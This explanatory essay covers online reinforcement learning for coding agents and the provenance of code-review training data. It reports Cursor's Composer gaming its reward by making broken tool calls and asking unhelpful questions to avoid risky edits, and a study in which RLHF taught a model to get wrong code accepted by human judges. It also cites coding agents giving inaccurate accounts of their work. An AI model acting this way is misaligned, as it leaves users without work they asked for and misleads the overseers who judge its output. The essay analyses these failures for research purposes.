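Cursor had already used live reactions to train Tab, its autocomplete model, to stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to help. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward from September 2025. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

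0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 per cent.

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. This is an improvement for autocomplete, where a missing suggestion does the user little harm. But an agent that has been asked to do a job usually fails if it does nothing.

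Composer's first loophole involved *tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer was never penalized for making them. Training still discouraged ordinary attempts on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, so it began making invalid calls on those tasks instead.

Composer's second loophole was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the rate of editing fell sharply.

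The table uses invented numbers to show why both responses were optimal. An edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. The task is hard enough that the user would keep only 20 per cent of edits.

| Composer's response to the hard task | Average reward before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Make the edit | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Make a broken tool call | 0 | −1 |
| Ask a question whose answer doesn't help | 0 | −0.7 |
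| Ask a question whose answer raises the chance of success to 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the repair, Composer would earn more on hard tasks by avoiding an edit in any way than by making it. On an easy task with a 90 per cent chance of success, an edit would earn 0.8, so Composer would still make it. A developer who checked only easy tasks would therefore miss the problem.

Cursor closed the first loophole by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. For the second, it reports only that it changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. The table uses one possible fix, in which a question gets the same reward as the later edit, minus 0.1 for the user's time. Asking then increases the reward only when the answer helps. A flat penalty for every question would also have restored the editing rate, but it would have discouraged useful questions too.

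Jackson and colleagues add that the incentive to ask "never reverses" because of a quirk of the reward, but they don't explain the quirk. This could happen if training rewards only edits that do better than the average edit and ignores turns without an edit. Take four tasks on which users would keep 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent of edits. The average is 60, so the model stops editing on the last two. The average of the remaining edits is now 80, so the model also stops editing on the 70 per cent task, even though most of those edits were good.

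The same behaviour can inflate the published results. Suppose Composer gets five easy tasks and five hard ones, with the success rates from the table. If it edits on all ten, 55 per cent of its edits persist. If it edits only on the easy ones, 90 per cent persist, but the number of lasting edits falls from 5.5 to 4.5. A persistence rate therefore needs to come with a count of completed tasks, which Cursor doesn't give for its A/B test.

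### What carries over to pull requests

The first loophole also applies to code review data, because researchers often discard failures when they prepare it. Meta's team left out diffs that had failed a build, a test or a lint check. That did no harm in supervised fine-tuning, where the model only imitates the examples that remain. In reinforcement learning on live reviews, the same filter would let an agent about to submit a bad patch avoid a penalty by breaking the build. Dropping abandoned or unreviewed pull requests would create a similar loophole.

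The second loophole carries over if the reward depends on criticism of particular lines. A shorter patch has fewer lines to criticise, so the agent could raise its score by leaving out tests or code that handles unusual input. Reviewers can object to what is missing, which offers some protection if the trainer scores the whole pull request and keeps those objections in the data. But Tufano and colleagues deliberately removed requests for tests from their 2021 dataset of Java reviews.

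A user in an editor may answer an agent's question in seconds, while a pull request reviewer may take a day and may not know what the person who made the request wanted. A trainer who applied the editor's small penalty for questions to pull requests would probably get an agent that asks reviewers too many questions.

Cursor's five-hour cycle would be very hard to copy with code reviews. If a review takes 24 hours, the model would have changed almost five times before the review was finished. There are also far fewer reviews than editor interactions. Tab alone handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, more than 400 times the number of pull requests in the whole AIDev collection. But reviewers read code to find faults and often explain their objections. Those explanations could serve as text hints like those Cursor used for Composer 2.5, whereas an unexplained rejection in the editor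 could not.

### Approval without correctness

Avoiding work is fairly easy to notice, but a model can also gain approval by writing wrong code that people accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would have this effect. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

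The team didn't have enough human verdicts for training, so it instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had written each program.

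| Human judgements | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, as a share of all verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs accepted as correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The second row covers only problems that both versions got wrong.)

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The judges' errors rose by 14.4 points. With correctness nearly constant, extra approvals of correct programs would have reduced errors, so practically all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become lazier.

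When the team instead rewarded programs for true correctness, the model did improve, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The narrow reward therefore caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten judges. Nine of them made more errors after the training, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

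Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise more serious doubts in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code for the experiments, which also included a reading task, and found that the training program had cut most of the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answers. When they used a newer model, restored the full stories and made other repairs, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent in one version of the task, and the reward hacking disappeared.

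The programming experiment also cut off part of roughly a third of its problems in the same way, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics did not rerun this experiment or any of the human judgements. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming result. The original team replies there that cutting long inputs is common in practice. The result still counts as evidence, but 14 points is a poor estimate of what would happen in a well-built system.

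The critics also agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions. Composer's live training relies on such reactions too.

Newer evidence suggests that programmers still accept a lot of wrong AI output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge *assertions*, statements in code about what must be true when it runs. An example from the online shop would be `assert average_rating([]) is None`. The programmers correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The experiment did not train a model on these verdicts, but a trainer who used them as rewards would often have rewarded false statements, and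 could have learned little from the programmers' confidence about which verdicts were wrong.

### Faults that users notice too late

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes the hacking harder to miss. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object when the model fails them, and each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. Simulated training needs people to watch for such problems. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at another point used only the terminal, so Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits.

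The argument holds for faults that users notice before Cursor records the reward. Let *d* be the probability that a user notices a fault in time. With the payoffs used above, a faulty edit earns on average

(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*.

If users notice 90 per cent of such faults in time, faulty edits earn −0.8 and training makes them less likely. If users notice 10 per cent, faulty edits earn 0.8, almost as much as correct ones.

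The shop's maintainer would probably discover the crash in `mean_rating` as soon as she opened a new product's page. But she might not discover that discount codes stop working a day early until a customer complained weeks later. Cursor received most feedback on Composer within an hour of a suggested edit, so training would have counted the discount edit as a success. It would also have counted an edit that only appeared to resolve a review comment as a success if the reviewer didn't look closely. As the security scans of SWE-chat's commits showed, an edit staying in the code is weak evidence that it has no hidden faults.

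Cursor's two cases also support its argument less than they seem to. In the first, Cursor had discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so users' annoyance at them could not reduce the reward. In the second, Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits. Cursor noticed and fixed both problems, which supports watching a live system closely, but users' reactions alone had not corrected the model.

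Waiting longer before recording the reward would raise *d*, but the feedback would then describe an older version of the model. Jackson and colleagues expect this trade-off to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often but will judge a finished result, which should make the feedback clearer. They will also have more code to check at once. A trainer could also turn each late bug report into a test that every new version must pass before release. This would also work for faults that reviewers miss and customers find months after a merge.

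### Showing reviewers the agent's steps

Reviewers might notice more faults in time if they could see the agent's *trajectory*, the record of the messages, commands and test results that led to its patch. In November, Luo, Gao and colleagues tested whether this record improves code review (*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, 2026), using AI agents rather than people as reviewers.

The team had three combinations of model and software attempt 113 programming tasks. A language model compared each of the 339 patches with the task's reference solution and wrote 882 comments in total on the differences, which the team used to define what a good review should mention. In a separate check on 100 human pull requests, a similar procedure recovered 81 per cent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. The AI reviewers then examined the patches with different amounts of information.

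| Information given besides the patch and repository | Comments recovered | Comments explaining a failed task | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Messages only | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Trajectory organised into questions to check | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

(The third column rests on only 51 comments.)

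The full trajectory helped in four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool. In the other two, both with code by GPT-5.6 Sol, it slightly lowered the share of comments recovered. The reviewers retrieved only about 10 per cent of the text, so most of it made no difference. Organising the trajectory into questions worked better but took more time and money.

In one case, an agent added a new way to convert data in a Python library and wrote in its messages that developers' own conversion functions would still run. To test this, the reviewer registered a function that always returned 999, ran the new code, and got 1, so the agent's assumption was false. A reviewer who saw only the patch would not have known that the agent had relied on this assumption.

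Some of the gain may come from the user's original request, which the trajectory contains and which reviewers without the trajectory didn't receive. A reviewer who knows what the user asked for can more easily see what is missing, even without knowing how the agent worked. A group given only the patch and the request would have separated the effect of the request from that of the rest of the trajectory. Luo and colleagues also did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, so the extra comments recovered may have come with extra false alarms.

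It is uncertain whether human reviewers would benefit, because they have less patience for long records and an agent's explanation may persuade them even when it is false. *Between the Commits* (2026) checked what two coding agents told their user during the development of a program written entirely by AI. About 23 per cent of Claude's responses and 22 per cent of Codex's contained at least one inaccuracy.

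Training on the verdicts of reviewers who read the trajectory would add another problem, because the agent's messages would affect its reward. The agent could earn approval by describing its work more reassuringly, without improving the code. Test results are safer to show because the agent doesn't write them, but it does choose which tests to run, so a reviewer who relies on the results would also need to check that the tests cover what the user asked for.

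## AI reviewers and AI fixers in the review record

Luo and colleagues used AI reviewers in an experiment. On GitHub, AI reviewers now also comment on real pull requests alongside people, and agents write many of the fixes. Anyone who collects these records as human feedback needs to know what share of the comments and fixes people wrote.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied the subset of AIDev that covers repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in this subset, 61 per cent had no recorded review. To compare agents' work with people's, the team then kept only repositories with pull requests from both, which left 9,616 by agents and 5,574 by people.

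| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received a review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Only AI reviewers, as a share of those reviewed | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Only human reviewers | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Both | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Review comments written by AI | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Human comments that were commands to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

A command might read "@coderabbit fix lint failure". Another 8.5 per cent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were about automated checks. That leaves 4,164 of 23,081 comments (18 per cent) as possible human feedback on an agent's code, including remarks such as "lgtm" and "thanks".

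Leaving out agents' pull requests is not enough to avoid AI feedback, because more than half of the reviewed pull requests by people also had only AI reviewers (last column of the table).

Duma and colleagues began with AIDev's labels. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their account names, labels that the tools add, and information stored with each commit. The team then searched the supposedly human pull requests for bot usernames and mentions of AI tools, and checked the matches by hand. They removed 1,044, which is 16 per cent of the 6,618 human pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb counted in AIDev. They also found 1,127 comments by automated accounts that GitHub listed as ordinary users. They sorted the human comments using text patterns, which agreed with manual labels on 96.5 per cent of 800 comments.

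None of these checks can detect an AI comment that someone posts under their own name, so the true AI share is probably higher. The study may also miss some human review, because it counts a pull request as unreviewed if a maintainer read and approved it without comment.

The change was fast at one company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). As AI-written pull requests grew to about 90 per cent of the total, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Each human reviewer's load roughly doubled.

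Among public repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent by February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). But people may be writing less in each review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell in open-source AI research projects, whether or not the pull requests showed signs of AI use.

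### How AI suggestions differ from human ones

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects from 2022 to November 2025. The team looked up each bot account to see whether it used AI and identified 16 AI reviewers, which had started 56 per cent of the conversations.

Over 95 per cent of the AI comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. People also asked what the author had intended and pointed out project conventions. Their comments were easier to read, averaging about 70 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 43 for the AI comments.

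When an agent had written the code, 17 per cent of people's review comments were attempts to understand it, compared with 31 per cent when a person had written it. The share of comments that made a suggestion without asking a question or naming a weakness was 32.6 per cent for agents' code and 11.7 per cent for people's. It makes sense not to spend time persuading an agent, but a comment that gives an order without a reason is less useful for training, because a model can learn from it what to change in this patch but not when the same change would be right elsewhere.

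AI reviewers wrote out replacement code much more often than people did, and authors used it much less often.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted, among suggestions for improving code | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| Adopted, among suggestions for fixing defects | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Average lines added by an adopted suggestion | 0.087 | 0.241 |

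Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit changed the line, left it closer to the suggestion than to the original, and survived into merged code. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions, only 28.7 per cent were incorrect, and for 24.0 per cent someone had fixed the problem another way.

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 14,500 adopted human suggestions and 14,600 adopted AI suggestions. Keeping only adopted suggestions would therefore produce a training set about half written by AI.

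The last row covers 8,985 adopted suggestions that changed source code. Every 100 adopted AI suggestions added about 24 lines, compared with about 9 for human suggestions. Total *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the separate paths through a program, rose by an average of 0.044 per AI suggestion and fell by 0.063 per human suggestion. These differences are small, and only 9 of the 111 measures tested differed significantly. The team did not control for programming language or pull request size, and suggestions from one AI reviewer, Greptile, reduced complexity. Still, a model trained on adopted suggestions as if humans had written them all would learn partly from edits that tend to make code longer.

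### Who repairs agents' merged code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied repairs to agents' work that came in new pull requests after the merge, unlike fix-up commits. Of the 263 fixes they verified, the agent that did the original work opened 69.6 per cent, people opened 27.4 per cent, and other agents or bots opened 3.0 per cent. Copilot opened 95 per cent of the fixes to its own work, and Codex 59 per cent. People opened 89.1 per cent of the fixes to human work.

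The account that opens a pull request may not have written every commit in it, so the team also classified the commits by login and message. In agents' fix pull requests, agents wrote 87.4 per cent of the commits on average, and 76.4 per cent of these pull requests contained only agent commits. Among all the agents' merged pull requests, that share was only 54.1 per cent.

These commit figures exclude Codex, which opened 103 of the 226 fix pull requests by agents. Its commits appear under the developer's own login, and fewer than 2 per cent carry any sign of AI. For the other agents, the team counted every unmarked commit as human, so the agents' real share may be higher.

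The study identifies who opened and committed the fixes but not who noticed the faults, so a maintainer's complaint may have prompted an agent's fix.

### How a click becomes a human correction

The online shop's `mean_rating` function shows how a pair written entirely by AI can enter a dataset as human work:

1. An agent submits the function, which crashes on a product without ratings.
2. An AI reviewer comments, "This fails on an empty list. Consider returning 0.0."
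3. The maintainer clicks a button to have an agent fix it. The agent adds the check, and the commit appears under her login, as Codex's commits do.
4. She sees that the page no longer crashes, resolves the thread and merges.
5. A researcher's program finds a comment, a change to the function and a human login. It stores the old and new versions as a human correction.

The maintainer judged the new version good enough to merge, but she didn't choose 0.0 over `None`. The product page will now show every new product as having "0.0 stars", as if customers had rated it badly. She had less influence than Google's reviewers, who reworded their comments until the model produced the edit they wanted.

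Let *q*(*y′*) be the probability that the fixing model writes *y′*, and *a*(*y′*) the probability that the maintainer accepts it. The share of stored corrections that have the form *y′* is then proportional to

*q*(*y′*) × *a*(*y′*).

Suppose the model returns 0.0 in 80 per cent of its fixes and `None` in 20 per cent. The maintainer prefers `None`, so she accepts 90 per cent of the `None` fixes and 60 per cent of the 0.0 fixes. For every 100 fixes the model proposes, the dataset gains 48 that return 0.0 and 18 that return `None`. The supposedly human corrections therefore include almost three times as many 0.0 fixes as `None` fixes, despite her preference.

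### Copying another model or reinforcing one's own

The effect of training on these pairs depends on which model wrote the fixes. If another company's model wrote them, the trained model copies that model's preferences. For example, a model that returned `None` half the time before training would move towards the dataset's 27 per cent. Copying can also be useful, because a weaker model may learn a stronger one's skills along with its habits.

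If the trained model wrote the fixes itself, it learns from its own output, filtered by people, so the result depends on the filter. The table starts with the model above, which returns `None` in 20 per cent of its fixes. The table assumes that the model writes new fixes in each round and that training makes it match the mix that passes the filter.

| Filter on the model's own fixes | `None` after one round | After five rounds |
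|---|---|---|
| The maintainer, with the acceptance rates above | 27% | 65% |
| A maintainer who accepts everything | 20% | 20% |
| The first maintainer, after an AI reviewer has blocked some fixes | 17% | 9% |

In the first row, the model gradually learns what the maintainer wants from her clicks. In the second, it learns nothing from them, though the dataset looks just as much like human feedback. The third row adds an AI reviewer built on the same model, which passes 90 per cent of the fixes that return 0.0 and 50 per cent of those that return `None`. The reviewer has the same preference as the model, and that preference outweighs the maintainer's, so the model moves away from what she wants.

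Coding agents and AI reviewers often come from the same product. Among agent pull requests with an AI review, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 208,145 reviewed by the agent's own product and 45,269 reviewed by another. In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers started only 928 conversations about agents' code, but in 94 per cent of them the agent was reviewing its own work. If the company behind such a product trains on these records, it risks reinforcing its own model's preferences, and any other developer that uses them trains its model to imitate that company's.

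### Which filters catch which cases

A *commit trailer* is a line at the end of a commit message, such as the "Co-authored-by: Claude" that Claude Code usually adds. Zi, Wu and colleagues (*AgentPack*, 2025) used these lines to find commits by Claude Code. They found Codex's pull requests by the link to the original conversation that Codex puts in the description. Account names and edit logs provide further evidence of AI involvement.

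| Filter | AI work it catches | AI work it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot accounts | Comments and commits from an AI tool's own account | Anything posted or committed under a person's login |
| Commit trailers | Commits that the agent signed | Unsigned commits, including nearly all of Codex's, and review comments |
| Links in descriptions | Pull requests opened with Codex | Fixes by an agent in a pull request that a person opened |
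| Edit logs | Individual lines by an agent, even in a commit that a person also worked on | Code from tools outside the log, and AI advice that a person typed in by hand |

In the shop example, a filter for bot accounts would remove the AI reviewer's comment but keep the agent's fix. A filter for commit trailers would also keep the fix, because it has no trailer naming the agent. An edit log would show that the agent wrote the new lines, but few projects have such logs, and Baumann and colleagues found clear matches to commits for fewer than half of the SWE-chat sessions.

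Filters can also remove too much. If the maintainer had added her own rounding to a commit with a Claude trailer, deleting the whole commit would lose her edit. A trainer could avoid this by recording separately who wrote the comment, who wrote the fix and who accepted it. The maintainer's click would then count as approval of the fix, much like a merge label, rather than as an example of code she would write.

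To tell copying from reinforcement, a trainer also has to know which model did the work, and a product's name may not be enough to identify it. Zi and colleagues note that Cursor can run on many models, so a Cursor signature doesn't show which one wrote the code.

### Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex

A company that builds its own model can also get into legal trouble by copying a rival. In June 2026, The Information reported that Meta's internal guidelines strictly limit how engineers in its applied AI engineering division use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A memo told teams to pause some tasks that used these tools and warned that the output could get into Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

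*Distillation* is training one model on another's output. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) describes Meta's worry as accidental distillation. The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* adds that company policy bars engineers from using AI output to create test tasks or analyse code, and still requires human review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing systems. Meta responded that it has clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

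The corrections to MetaCode's work that Meta requested the next month could include such output. An engineer who couldn't see what was wrong with a MetaCode patch might ask Claude Code to repair it and submit the result, which Meta would receive as a human correction. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but commit trailers alone would not rule it out, because users can turn them off. Human review wouldn't solve the problem either, since an engineer who approves Claude's repair contributes no more than the shop's maintainer did with her click.

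Meta is better placed to prevent this than researchers who work from GitHub, because it can log what its engineers' tools do. But restricting rivals' tools doesn't keep MetaCode's own preferences out of its training data. If an engineer asks MetaCode to repair its own patch and submits the result unread, the correction contains no human choice about the code, even though rivals have no grounds to object to it.

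### The case for training on agents' edits

Zi and colleagues see agents' edits as an opportunity. Their dataset, AgentPack, contains 1.8 million code changes made with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent in public GitHub repositories between April and early October 2025. Agents usually explain their changes at greater length than people do. The typical description has 383 characters, compared with 43 and 57 in two earlier datasets, even though many unhelpful messages had already been removed from those. The team also treats people's decision to keep these changes as an indirect sign of quality.

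To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on 118,848 examples that changed Python files, about 6 per cent of the dataset. The models learned to produce the new code from the description and the old code. The researchers compared them with the same models trained on human commits. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first try in HumanEvalFix, a test in which models repair short Python functions with deliberately added bugs.

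| Model | No fine-tuning | Human commits | AgentPack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder, 1.3 billion parameters | 19 | 20 | 32 |
| DeepSeekCoder, 6.7 billion | 39 | 45 | 50 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 34 | 33 | 34 |

Three of the four models improved, and by more than they did when trained on human commits. On CanItEdit, a broader set of 105 editing problems, the same three models also improved a lot, but only one to three percentage points more than with human commits. Qwen3 gained practically nothing from either dataset. On a JavaScript version of HumanEvalFix, separate training on AgentPack's JavaScript changes raised all four models' scores by one to six points.

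This is good evidence that a trainer should not discard code just because an agent wrote it. It is much weaker evidence that human selection made the code good, because the team didn't compare changes that people kept with changes they rejected. Many rejected changes probably never reached GitHub. Selection may also have been loose, since Duma and colleagues found that many agent pull requests had no recorded review. Some of the gain could have come from the longer descriptions, and some from distillation, since these small models were learning from the output of far stronger ones. A leading company's model would probably gain less from training on code by agents no better than itself.

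The tests also measure only whether the edited code works. Both versions of the shop's function, one returning 0.0 for an unrated product and the other returning `None`, would pass a test that checks for a crash. A model can learn how to prevent the crash equally well from an agent's fix or a person's. But to learn which value the shop wants on its product page, the model needs a record of someone at the shop choosing one.
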